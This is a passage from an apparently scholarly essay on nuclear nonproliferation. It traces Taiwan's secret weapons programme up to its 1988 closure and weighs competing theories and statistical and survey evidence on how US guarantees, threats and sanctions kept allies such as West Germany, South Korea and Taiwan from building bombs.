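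Working only from heavily censored cables in 2007, Burr thought the institute might have been running a secret enrichment programme. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), a cable declassified in 2015, makes the discovery look less serious. It contains a letter in which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Chiang, now president, that Washington did not think Taiwan had deliberately tried to get round the 1977 agreement, since the status of laser research may have been unclear.

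He still warned that the consequences of another such case "would be drastic" and that Washington would have to consider ending nuclear exports altogether. The research had raised doubts about whether Washington could support an export licence for Taiwan's next power reactors. Unger was to demand an end to all laser work and a promise that no Taiwanese would research enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at home or abroad. He was also to complain that after fifteen months INER had not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal.

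Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang told him that the United States "should take the President's word". He said that Taiwan's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with the United States let Washington treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss the letter and told Unger to take nuclear matters to the foreign ministry from then on.

He still replied to Vance within a week, writing that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". State Department intelligence officers found the reply "highly reassuring" and had no evidence of a weapons programme, though they wanted to closely watch some of INER's projects. According to the National Security Archive, the American embassy concluded the same year that Taiwan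 was keeping its weapons "option open".

### What Washington could still withhold

On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing. It gave Taiwan the year's notice that the defence treaty required, and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980. American troops left in 1979, and the American Institute in Taiwan replaced the embassy. Some Taiwanese officials concluded that Taiwan should have nuclear weapons. One of them argued at a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others there strongly opposed him.

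The United States kept much of its influence over Taiwan as the defence treaty came to an end, because it could still withhold enriched uranium. Taiwan depended on this supply, and each new power reactor made losing it more damaging. The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act let the president suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. Vance relied on this threat in September 1978, when he knew his government was about to give up the treaty. He wrote of his interest in Taiwan's security, but he threatened to end only nuclear exports, not military support.

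US officials also protected Taiwan's nuclear promises during the break in relations. In December 1978 they were renegotiating its nuclear cooperation agreement, and the draft included a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978. This made Taiwan's fuel supply depend on those promises just as the military alliance was ending.

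Taiwan also still needed American arms. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, the United States is to supply enough for a "sufficient self-defense capability". According to the text in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, the president and Congress decide what that means in practice, and the president must promptly inform Congress of threats to the island. The law leaves open the possibility that the United States would fight for Taiwan but does not oblige it to.

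These looser arrangements may have been easier to use as leverage than a treaty. An administration can quietly delay an arms sale or a fuel licence, but breaking a treaty is public and worries other allies. Snyder argues that a guarantor bargains best with an ally when its own commitment is weak and ambiguous, which fits Taiwan after 1979 better than West Germany or South Korea.

Taiwan also could not safely defy the United States. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, David Albright and Andrea Stricker write that if it had, it would have lost reactor fuel, imports for its defence and civilian industries, and its closest ally. It would then have faced China without American support or a finished bomb. They also found that American and Chinese officials had shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear work.

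The weakening of American protection made Taiwan vulnerable to pressure, but it also gave Taiwan more reason to want a nuclear weapon. An American cable of June 1977 warned that Taiwan's "underlying security fears" would persist while "our protection becomes increasingly less credible", and that the problem might recur when American supervision relaxed. Weber attributes the programme's long life to these fears, and the problem did recur in the next decade.

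### A bomb within months

The Canadian reactor was supposed to be converted within about two years, but the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists meetings, feasibility studies and plans stretching into the 1980s. Another department memorandum, held by the National Security Archive, reports that the reactor meanwhile kept running "unabated". It was discharging 180 spent fuel rods a year, and about 2,000 had piled up in storage. The two governments were still arguing over who would pay to move them. Cable titles in a list from the declassification panel ISCAP (2014) show that they were discussing the conversion and a delay in the fuel shipments as late as 1987.

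Taiwan therefore kept a growing supply of plutonium in spent fuel that it could not yet process. According to Albright and Stricker, its military had decided early not to carry out a full-scale nuclear test, because the island was too small for an underground test and a test at sea was politically impossible. Scientists relied instead on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. The planned weapon was small enough to fit inside a modified fuel tank on a Taiwanese fighter aircraft. The United States had stopped Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a warhead to China, but had unwittingly helped it develop the aircraft.

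In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. He chose that period because the military did not think Taiwan could hold out longer against a Chinese attack. The order suggests that he wanted only to be able to build weapons once a war had started. But Washington could not count on discovering and stopping an attempt that took so little time. To produce weapons that quickly, Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant, and it began to build one in secret.

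### Chang Hsien-yi and the closure of the reactor

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, was telling the CIA about this work. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* (Lo and Chung) draws on his later oral history, which dates the agency's approach to 1982. In early January 1988 he and his family disappeared while on holiday, and the Americans took them to the United States. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) explains that Chang's information had become so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have identified him, and that a trial would have embarrassed both governments. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that Chang, speaking by video at his book launch in Taipei, said he had left because he feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons".

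Taiwanese politics also affected the timing. Chiang Ching-kuo was dying, and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. Albright and Stricker write that President Ronald Reagan's administration feared that Hau would seize power and order the production of weapons, and that it decided in 1987 to end the programme. Chiang died on 13 January 1988, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him.

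Soon after Chang's departure, American officials visited INER and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Accounts differ on the size of the installation. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), summarising a New York Times report, describes a secret plant whose construction Taiwan had halted under American pressure. Albright and Stricker describe a "relatively large" plant. These accounts may all refer to the same project, since a reprocessing plant is built around hot cells.

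Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle the installation and close the Canadian reactor. Lee gave Reagan a written guarantee. Taiwan shut the reactor down by March and handed over its heavy water. Fifty trucks filled the secret plant with concrete, using most of what the island produced in a day. According to Farley, Washington was no longer seriously worried by the end of the year. Over the next few years the Americans removed most of the reactor's spent fuel.

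### What the promises achieved

Each of Taiwan's promises was broader than the last because the Americans kept finding activities that the previous one had not stopped. Albright and Stricker credit the 1977 agreement with forcing a temporary halt to secret weapons work, but think its ambiguities let Taiwan resume that work.

It is unclear who broke the promises. The 1973 study team blamed some parts of the government, Tang openly disliked his government's policy, and Unger wanted to strengthen the "moderates" among Taiwan's nuclear officials. Chiang may have been deceiving the Americans, or soldiers and scientists may have been acting without his approval, in which case even sincere promises from him could not bind them. Either way, American officials had obtained the promises by threatening Taiwan's electricity supply, and had done little about the fear of China that made some Taiwanese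 want a bomb.

Taiwan's promises were still useful because they gave Washington the right to inspect. Inspectors found an exit in the fuel pond, and American teams got the hot laboratory closed and the laser research stopped. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, calls these added controls essential to stopping the second attempt at plutonium separation in the late 1980s. But "unlimited access" to nuclear facilities does little to expose a plant that a government hides or calls something else. Reactor inspectors are also unlikely to find much evidence of simulations or high-explosive tests.

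Chang could tell the Americans what his colleagues intended to do with the equipment, which inspectors usually had to infer. Albright and Stricker conclude that he was not an informant in the 1970s, so Washington probably had at least one other source then. Many of the intelligence records are still secret, which makes it hard to separate his contribution from that of satellites, inspectors and other agents. He was near the top of INER, so his information probably mattered a great deal in 1987.

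The settlement of 1988 lasted longer than the earlier ones. Lee's promise may have been more sincere than Chiang's, and a secret programme would have been harder to run in a democracy with a free press. But Taiwan had also lost its reactor, heavy water and secret plant, and would soon lose most of its spent fuel. Albright and Stricker estimate that if a Taiwanese government changed its mind, it would now need several years to rebuild what had been lost.

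## Competing explanations of why the programmes stopped

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all stopped short of building a bomb, though the strength of American protection differed greatly among them. Some political scientists think this protection stopped such programmes because it made allies feel safe, while others think it did so because allies could lose it. Some think protection had little to do with why the programmes stopped.

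### Reassurance

The simplest explanation is that an ally that trusts its guarantee does not need nuclear weapons. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber stressed the value of guarantees in a 2014 article, and van Hooft writes that the United States worked against the spread of nuclear weapons mostly through security assurances. If this explanation is right, allies with firm guarantees should rarely start weapons programmes, and an ally that starts one after its protection weakens should stop once the guarantor restores it.

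Lanoszka agrees that reassurance can prevent a programme but doubts that it can easily end one. He objects that many accounts treat the fear of abandonment as constant, and so cannot explain why a government begins a programme when it does. He expects the fear to rise sharply when the guarantor makes large troop cuts without the ally's agreement. The ally's confidence is then hard to restore, because the guarantor has shown that it would prefer to spend less on troops, and the budget problem behind the cuts may remain.

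South Korea fits the reassurance explanation best. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, also attribute its restraint to renewed American guarantees. Park turned to nuclear weapons around the time of Nixon's troop cut and suspended the programme after the American show of force at Panmunjom. But he had given up the French plant seven months before that show of force.

West Germany is harder to explain. Miller calls the American commitment there perhaps the strongest in the country's history, yet Bonn was still interested in nuclear weapons. Lanoszka's version explains this better, because Adenauer's talks with France and Italy followed reports of troop cuts. Reassurance explains Taiwan least well. Taiwan gave up its reactor and its secret plant in 1988, when it had no treaty or American troops and no prospect of getting either back.

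### Protection as something to lose

Gerzhoy also begins with the fear of abandonment, but concludes that the guarantor has to make the ally choose between the guarantee and the bomb. An ally facing a dangerous enemy can never be sure that the guarantor will keep its word in the future, so it wants the bomb as insurance as well as the guarantee. The guarantor threatens to end its military protection if the programme continues, and promises to maintain or increase it if the programme stops. Whether this works depends on how far the ally relies on the guarantor for its defence.

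An ally should therefore resist the threat if it could defend itself, and otherwise give in. Debs and Monteiro cite Israel as a state that built a bomb despite American threats of abandonment. Israel may not count against Gerzhoy's argument, because it had failed to get a firm American guarantee in the 1950s and 1960s and so had less to lose.

South Korea fits Gerzhoy's theory less well. It depended heavily on American troops, but the plan Kissinger approved to stop the French plant ruled out threats to the security relationship. Taiwan in 1988 fits worst, since Washington no longer had a defence treaty it could threaten to end or promise to keep. Gerzhoy could answer that arms sales and the possibility of American intervention were still a form of protection. That would save the theory but extend it to almost any state that buys American weapons.

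Lanoszka sees a paradox in the argument. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it would seem to confirm that fear and give it more reason to arm. Lanoszka adds that the threat is hard to carry out. Ending an American treaty involves Congress and several government departments, and in Taiwan's case the process took most of a decade. Other allies might begin to doubt their own guarantees, and the enemy might see an opportunity to attack.

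The reply is that the threat Gerzhoy describes is conditional. The protector threatens to withdraw if the ally continues its weapons programme, so the ally can reduce the danger of abandonment by stopping. When Carter announced that American troops would leave South Korea, Park could not have kept them there by giving up a programme he had already suspended. A government that wants a bomb in case its protection fails one day can therefore consistently give up the programme if continuing it would end that protection now.

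Lanoszka anticipates this reply and says that even a conditional threat may deepen the fear of abandonment. Research on coercion partly supports him. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly argues that coercion by strong states succeeds only about a third of the time, often because targets expect to suffer even if they comply. He describes an "assurance dilemma" in which making a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish a compliant target less credible. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, the credibility of such promises depends on the coercing state's power and its reputation for restraint.

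The dilemma may be worse between allies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes a promise not to harm a state that complies from a promise to defend an ally. An enemy can keep the first promise by doing nothing. A guarantor that has threatened to withdraw protection has to promise that it will still fight for the ally if it gives up its programme, a promise the ally already doubted.

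### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation helps to show when Lanoszka's objection holds. The numbers are only an illustration, not estimates for any country. Let G be the value to the ally of the guarantor's protection, and B the value of having its own bomb. The ally believes that the guarantor would protect it with probability r1 if it stops the programme and r2 if it continues. Continuing also brings other penalties, such as the loss of loans or reactor fuel, with a total cost of c. The ally stops if:

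(r1 − r2)G + c > B

The left side is what the ally loses by continuing. With G fixed at 100, the results are:

| Situation | r1 | r2 | c | B | Loss from continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted guarantee, conditional threat | 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | 40 | 65 | Stops |
| Trusted guarantee, no threat to protection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Continues |
| Less trust, conditional threat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 60 | 40 | Continues |
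| Less trust, certain abandonment if it continues | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | Evenly balanced |
| Less trust, heavier penalties | 0.5 | 0.2 | 35 | 60 | 65 | Stops |

A threat works by widening the gap between r1 and r2. If the ally expects the same protection whatever it does, the gap is zero, no matter how firm the guarantee is. Reassurance can then work only by making the ally feel safe enough to value a bomb of its own less. In the second row, B would have to fall from 40 to below 10.

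Lanoszka's objection holds if the threat also damages the ally's trust in what will happen after it stops its programme. For example, if the threat lowers r1 from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first row, the ally loses only 35 by continuing, less than the 40 it gains from a bomb, so it continues. The threat would do more harm if it also raised B. For Gerzhoy's reply to work, the ally must therefore believe the promise attached to the conditional threat.

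The fourth row shows the limit of threats when trust is low. Even if the ally is certain that the guarantor will abandon it for continuing, the loss only equals the value of the bomb. The ally already half expects the guarantor to fail it, so it has little protection to lose. Economic penalties can still tip the decision because their cost does not depend on whether the guarantor would fight. But they work only if the ally believes they will end once it complies. Miller (2019) therefore recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful after a nuclear bargain.

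Miller asked Gerzhoy how much assurance an ally needs, and in particular how many troops and what kind of consultation. In the first row of the calculation, r1 must be above 0.65 for the ally to stop. If c rises to 25, r1 only has to be above 0.5. The assurance needed therefore varies with the other pressures on the ally, so the answer can't be a fixed number of divisions.

In *The only choice is both choices*, Korda (2018) similarly argues from the histories of West Germany and South Korea that assurance or coercion alone is likely to produce hedging. Combining them gives the ally a reason to stop and less reason to want the bomb. Taiwan in the late 1970s, which faced coercion with little assurance, fits this pattern.

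The formula simplifies by treating a government as one person with settled beliefs, although Taiwan's president, soldiers and scientists may have wanted different things. It also assumes the ally can finish the bomb if it chooses to continue.

### Fuel, loans and the fear of sanctions

Lanoszka thinks a guarantor has the best chance of stopping an ally's nuclear programme if it exploits the ally's economic and technological dependence (c in the formula). It could restrict trade, cut aid or attack the ally's currency. He considers sanctions especially promising when they target nuclear work directly, by denying the ally the credit, technology and materials it needs for reactors.

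A civilian nuclear programme can make a country easier to stop from building weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that such programmes make governments more vulnerable to sanctions and attract monitoring that can expose weapons work. South Korea and Taiwan gained nuclear expertise from their reactors, but the reactors also relied on loans and fuel that Washington could withhold.

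Lanoszka expects only limited results from sanctions. Nationalism may make people willing to endure hardship, and governments learn to work around restrictions. An ally should also foresee the penalties and weigh them before starting a programme. But it may underestimate them. Lanoszka also cites Daniel Drezner's finding that states rarely impose sanctions on allies, but when they do, they win more concessions than they do from adversaries.

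The argument from economic dependence fits West Germany worst, as the dispute over troop costs showed. Lanoszka instead explains the treaty decision through German domestic politics. He also notes that South Korea and Taiwan, over which the United States had much more leverage, both resumed suspicious nuclear work after Washington pressured them.

Debs and Monteiro object to explanations that rest mainly on the supply of technology. They argue that nuclear weapons contribute so much to a state's survival that a determined government will pay more for the equipment, find another seller or do the work itself, as several nuclear powers did. South Korea's experience is evidence against this argument, at least over a few years, because Park's engineers had no source of plutonium once France stalled and Canada dropped the research reactor.

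A guarantor also has to want to use its leverage. Lanoszka argues that American interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons varied with other aims. Washington wanted better relations with Beijing, which gave it an extra reason to restrain Taiwan, but President Ford's administration pressed Japan less hard than it could have. Taliaferro, in *Defending Frenemies*, finds that Washington's ultimate aims from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush were to contain Soviet influence and enlist China against Moscow. The officials in Seoul who thought the Americans might come to tolerate a Korean bomb, as they seemed to tolerate Israel's, therefore had some reason to think so.

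In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions kept governments that feared them from starting weapons programmes. In his account, the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. The governments that started programmes after that were the ones least likely to give in, so sanctions look like a failure to anyone who studies only the cases in which Washington imposed them.

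Miller's theory predicts that fewer states would start programmes after the late 1970s, but that sanctions would rarely stop programmes already under way. Reviewing Miller's later book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, Julia MacDonald finds his emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing and well supported.

Lanoszka is less persuaded by the argument from reputation, because Washington handled South Korea and Taiwan quietly, and a state can only build a reputation through actions that others know about. His objection is reasonable for the 1970s cases, although the 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act was public.

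Taiwan fits Miller's theory badly on both counts. It started work on a secret reprocessing plant in the 1980s despite Vance's warning about nuclear exports, and American officials stopped the work once it was under way. Miller could plausibly reply that sanctions still limited Taiwan to hedging, but such a plant was much more than Washington had meant to allow.

### Why start a programme that Washington will end?

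Miller also asked Gerzhoy why an ally that depends on its guarantor enough to stop when threatened would not foresee the threat and refrain from starting. Miller suggests that before the 1970s Washington had no credible reputation for enforcing restraint, so Bonn may not have expected such harsh pressure. This is a reasonable explanation for West Germany, but a poor one for Taiwan in 1985 because it applies only to the period before the 1970s.

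Miller also raises secrecy as a possible explanation, and it fits Taiwan better. An ally that expects to escape detection sees little difference between r1 and r2, because it expects the guarantor to keep protecting it without knowing about the programme. The penalties in c also seem remote. Once American officials discover the programme, the ally faces a much worse choice than it thought it was making.

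Some governments may also start a programme to win concessions in exchange for stopping it. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that the spread of nuclear weapons can strengthen a great power's commitments, which would make even an unfinished programme useful to an ally that feels neglected. Lanoszka doubts that allies often bluff in this way. A signal strong enough for the guarantor to notice may provoke the enemy, while a weaker one may achieve nothing. He also finds it odd that an ally unsure what the guarantor will do would choose a plan that depends on predicting the guarantor's response.

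Lanoszka's doubts are fair where an ally has no real interest in a bomb. But an ally can want the weapon and still be willing to give up its programme for a better guarantee. Park may have pursued his programme both to get a bomb and to bargain for a better guarantee.

Conditional threats may even encourage allies to start programmes. To make an ally stop, the guarantor has to promise to keep protecting it if it stops. An ally that believes this promise can start a programme, stop when the guarantor objects and keep its protection, having lost some money and goodwill. To deter such attempts, the guarantor would have to punish allies even if they stopped, but then an ally caught with a programme would have less reason to stop.

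### Weak allies and strong ones

Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons. It is willing if it faces a grave threat and no ally reliably protects it. It has the opportunity if an enemy would not dare to attack before the bomb is ready, either because the state is strong or because it has a powerful ally.

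The guarantor's protection therefore makes a bomb seem less necessary but also shields the programme from attack. Debs and Monteiro conclude that an ally with partial or unreliable protection may be in the best position to build a bomb, since it still wants one and its enemy still hesitates to strike. They count Pakistan in the 1980s as such an ally. It had moderate American protection, doubted that the protection would last, and built a bomb.

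This is another answer to Lanoszka's paradox. Abandonment may well increase an ally's wish for a bomb, but it also exposes a weak ally to attack before the bomb is finished. In the numerical illustration, one ally continues because it would lose 40 and gain 60. If it believes it has only an even chance of finishing the weapon, the bomb's expected value falls to 30, and it stops. Rostow's warning that West Germany might be destroyed during a "very difficult period" follows the same logic.

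Debs and Monteiro therefore recommend different methods for weak and strong allies. Threats to withdraw support, combined with inspections and sanctions, should work on an ally that is weak compared with its enemies. A relatively strong ally could protect its programme even if the guarantor left, so the guarantor must either offer troops, weapons or firmer pledges, or accept that the ally may build a bomb. Strong allies also need less help to feel safe, so the guarantor can offer them less.

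Some scholars classify Taiwan and West Germany as cases of coercion and South Korea as a case of reassurance. Coercion explains Taiwan well, since it could not face China alone. Reassurance is a weaker explanation for South Korea, because Park Chung-hee gave up the French reprocessing plant under threats to withhold loans and nuclear cooperation.

West Germany is the hardest case for Debs and Monteiro's theory. Miller points out that the United States shared Bonn's one serious security threat, the Soviet Union, and was heavily committed to countering it. By the theory's conditions, Bonn should not have wanted a bomb. Debs and Monteiro could answer that a guarantee must also be reliable in the future, and Adenauer plainly doubted that American troops would stay. But if doubts about the future are enough to make a well-protected ally want a bomb, their view of what allies want comes close to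 Gerzhoy's, and it becomes hard to name a guarantee that would satisfy any ally.

Debs and Monteiro also argue that threats need not appear in the record, because governments that foresee the consequences often give in before anyone states them. This fits Egon Bahr's worry in 1968 about straining relations with the protector, and it weakens the argument that Gerzhoy is wrong because explicit warnings to Bonn are scarce. But their absence could equally mean that nobody intended a threat. Historians need evidence that leaders changed course because they feared abandonment, and the German records contain only some of it.

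### Explanations that begin inside the ally

Other scholars give alliances a much smaller role. Etel Solingen argues that nuclear decisions depend on how a country's rulers try to stay in power. Rulers who rely on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons, which would frighten their neighbours and isolate the economy, while those who favour self-sufficiency and nationalism are more likely to want them. Solingen makes exceptions for outward-looking governments whose inward-looking neighbours seek nuclear weapons, and for countries that already had them when their economic strategy changed.

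On this view, a programme should end when an outward-looking coalition takes power, and changes in the guarantee should matter little. South Korea is hard to explain this way. Its interest in nuclear weapons rose after one American troop cut, fell in 1976 and rose again when Carter announced another, although Park ruled throughout. Debs and Monteiro add that some inward-looking governments built bombs, as in China, Pakistan and North Korea, while those in Egypt, Iraq and Libya did not.

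Jacques Hymans puts more weight on leaders' beliefs. The leaders most drawn to nuclear weapons, whom he calls "oppositional nationalists", combine fear of an enemy with great confidence in their own nation. They want the bomb partly for its own sake, so a programme should depend heavily on who is in office. West Germany offers some support for this kind of explanation, because Kiesinger resisted the NPT and Brandt signed it within weeks of taking office. South Korea again fits badly, because Park both began and suspended the weapons programme.

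Debs and Monteiro ask where leaders' beliefs come from. A leader's sense of danger must partly reflect the country's actual enemies and allies. Beliefs still matter, though, since Kiesinger and Brandt disagreed about how much the nuclear option was worth even though they faced the same Soviet army and had the same American guarantor less than a year apart.

Hymans has also argued that badly managed programmes make slow progress. This fits the South Korean case, where CIA analysts attributed Park's willingness to stop partly to poor work at the weapons laboratory. Debs and Monteiro reply that bad management explains delay but not a decision to give up. Bad management can still contribute to that decision, because a slow programme costs more and gives the guarantor and the enemy more time to act.

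Maria Rublee credits the norm against nuclear weapons that grew up around the NPT with stopping the programmes. Taiwan fits her explanation worst, because it ratified the treaty in 1970 and then spent much of the next two decades working towards a bomb. Four of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons did so after the treaty took effect. Debs and Monteiro also note that both superpowers promoted the treaty largely to keep West Germany from going nuclear, so what looks like a shared norm may partly be superpower pressure.

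Mitchell Reiss offers the simpler explanation that countries abandon their programmes when the danger that prompted them fades. This is plausible for West Germany, whose relations with the Soviet bloc had improved. It does not explain why Taiwan stopped, since Taiwan still faced a much stronger China in 1988, or why South Korea did, since North Korea had just killed two American officers when Park suspended his programme.

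These explanations can all be partly true, and most of the outcomes had more causes than were necessary to produce them. HCSS (2020), a Dutch research centre, makes this point in a review of Lanoszka's book and adds that this makes it difficult to say which cause mattered most. Park, for example, might still have suspended his programme in December 1976 if either the American show of force or the failures in his laboratory had not happened.

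## What statistics and other allies' histories show

Historians cannot isolate the effect of one cause when several push a government the same way, as they did Park's in 1976. Statistical studies try to get round this by comparing many countries over many years. If American protection restrains allies, protected states should start weapons programmes less often than unprotected states that face similar dangers and have similar industries.

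### Comparing many countries

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined such a comparison with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees "significantly reduce" protected states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In a statistical article, "significantly" normally means that chance alone would rarely produce the result, and the effect may be large or small. But the political scientist Lauren Sukin writes in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* that cross-country studies contradict each other on whether guarantees take the place of an ally's own weapons.

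The disagreement may stem partly from the fact that guarantees take several forms, and allies do not welcome all of them. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter, 2014) distinguishes alliances from other commitments, such as nuclear weapons stationed abroad. Any of these can reduce an ally's fear of abandonment and so its wish for a bomb. But an ally may refuse to host foreign nuclear weapons if it thinks they could drag it into a war.

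Stationed nuclear weapons also seem to add little to an ally's safety. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compiled a dataset of nuclear weapons deployed in foreign countries between 1950 and 2000, and found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power helped to deter attacks. Their shorter summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), adds that the alliance did more to prevent armed conflict than weapons on the ally's territory did. This finding is consistent with Lanoszka's view that allies value conventional troops above American warheads. However, Fuhrmann and Sechser measured whether allies were attacked, and a government that has not been attacked may still be frightened enough to want a bomb.

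Narang's *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* found that allies without nuclear weapons were less likely to pursue them when their alliance with a nuclear power had more precise terms and closer military institutions. These allies also spent less on defence and had fewer other alliances, as one would expect if they felt safe. Causation could run the other way, though, because a guarantor may prefer to build close institutions with allies it already trusts not to seek a bomb.

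Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. To explain this pattern, he tested his argument about sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own dataset of American sanctions against weapons programmes. He found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain.

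His measure of dependence covers both trade and security. A dependent state might therefore have abstained because it feared losing American loans, as Miller's emphasis on sanctions suggests, or American protection, as Gerzhoy would expect. The timing of the decline in new programmes is also hard to interpret, because any of three changes in the 1970s could have contributed to it. The NPT took effect in 1970, the main exporters began to coordinate their nuclear sales after India's test in 1974, and Congress began to make American aid conditional on nuclear restraint in 1976.

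In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell retested 31 variables that earlier studies had used to explain why states seek nuclear weapons. He found that none consistently explained or predicted which states sought them, and that the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. Bell used three techniques, which Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect alongside different combinations of other variables to see whether the effect holds. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests repeatedly divide the data to look for more complicated patterns.

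Bell did not conclude that the variables have no effect, since a real cause can fail such tests if researchers measure it badly or if it works indirectly. Solingen and Malnight also complain that the 31 variables leave out the political strength of rulers who favour an open economy. That factor is Solingen's own explanation, so she has a stake in the criticism, but Bell could indeed test only what earlier researchers had measured.

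### When a firm promise raises support for a bomb

Denis Healey, the British defence minister from 1964 to 1970, said that American retaliation had to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Like most writers on the subject, he assumed that a more credible promise is more reassuring. Sukin (2020) proposed in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* that a more credible promise can also frighten people in the protected country into wanting their own bomb.

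In *Yongusil 103*, Sukin (2021) reports testing this with survey experiments in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. Some respondents read that the United States would be very likely to use nuclear weapons if North Korea used them against the South, while a control group did not. In 2019, 71 per cent of those who read this supported a South Korean bomb, compared with 58 per cent of the control group. If people saw the American guarantee as a substitute for a national bomb, support should have fallen.

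Sukin calls her explanation "unwanted use". A guarantor makes its promise credible by showing that it is ready to use nuclear weapons. But a war would probably take place in or near the ally's territory, so the ally would suffer more from escalation and may prefer more caution. The guarantor also has a reason to react more strongly than this ally would like, because its other allies and enemies are watching. With its own bomb, the ally could rely less on the guarantor and have more influence over whether anyone uses nuclear weapons. Unlike in ordinary entrapment, the dispute concerns the ally's own security, and the ally fears how the guarantor would defend it.

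The respondents' other answers support this account. Most believed that the United States would bring South Korea into an avoidable conflict, and those who opposed using nuclear weapons were the most likely to react against a credible guarantee. Some wrote that they wanted a bomb "to contain the United States". Sukin also points to 2013, when American B-52 and B-2 bombers flew over South Korea and added to fears of escalation. B-52 flights had helped to reassure Park in 1976, so the same display of force can reassure some people and alarm others.

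In the 2019 survey, 72 per cent of those who supported a bomb still wanted one after reading that sanctions would certainly follow. But it is easy to accept hypothetical hardship in a survey, and a government that had to pay for oil and repay foreign loans might choose differently.

*Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and Jeong 2025) re-examined the question with a 2023 poll of 1,008 South Koreans. Respondents who expected the United States to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons were about 8 percentage points more likely to support a South Korean bomb, after adjusting for other attitudes and for characteristics such as age and income. This agrees with Sukin's finding, although Kim and Jeong cite several earlier Korean studies that found the opposite.

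But they reject her explanation, because fear of entrapment had no detectable effect in any of their five statistical models. They also criticise her sample, which included relatively few people over 48. They think many South Koreans trust the Americans today but expect the alliance to weaken, and would rather build a bomb while it still protects them. Respondents who thought the alliance was losing importance as the United States declined relative to China were 7.5 to 8.7 points more likely to support a bomb. Pessimism about relations with North Korea had a similar effect.

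Kim and Jeong did not quite test Sukin's mechanism. They asked whether the alliance might entangle South Korea in regional disputes irrelevant to its interests, whereas Sukin's respondents feared nuclear escalation over Korea itself. They also compared people who already held different views. Someone who likes strong military responses may both expect American nuclear retaliation and want a Korean bomb, without one causing the other. Sukin avoided this problem by assigning the information at random.

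If Kim and Jeong's explanation is right, it would matter more for American leverage, because an ally that expects the guarantor to leave anyway has less reason to give up a weapons programme and good reason to start one early.

Sukin repeated her experiment in Britain in 2021, asking 1,233 people to imagine a Russian attack on a NATO member. She randomly varied whether Russia used nuclear weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether British officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. Of those who read that an American nuclear response was likely, 36 per cent approved of more investment in British nuclear weapons, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that it was unlikely and 30 per cent of those who expected a conventional response.

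These differences are small for a survey of this size. A rough calculation from Sukin's standard errors gives the gap between 36 and 33 per cent a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. She also estimated that credibility raised support by 10 to 12 points more when the promised response was nuclear than when it was conventional. Those estimates have standard errors of about 6 points, and only the largest estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level. The British results make a large reassuring effect unlikely, but they are weak evidence that credible guarantees backfire. Respondents were also judging whether to spend more on nuclear weapons, since Britain already has them.

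These surveys cannot explain what Park or Chiang Ching-kuo did, since neither needed voters' approval for a secret programme. The surveys are more relevant to democratic South Korea, where an American president who makes nuclear threats to reassure the government may alarm the public.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

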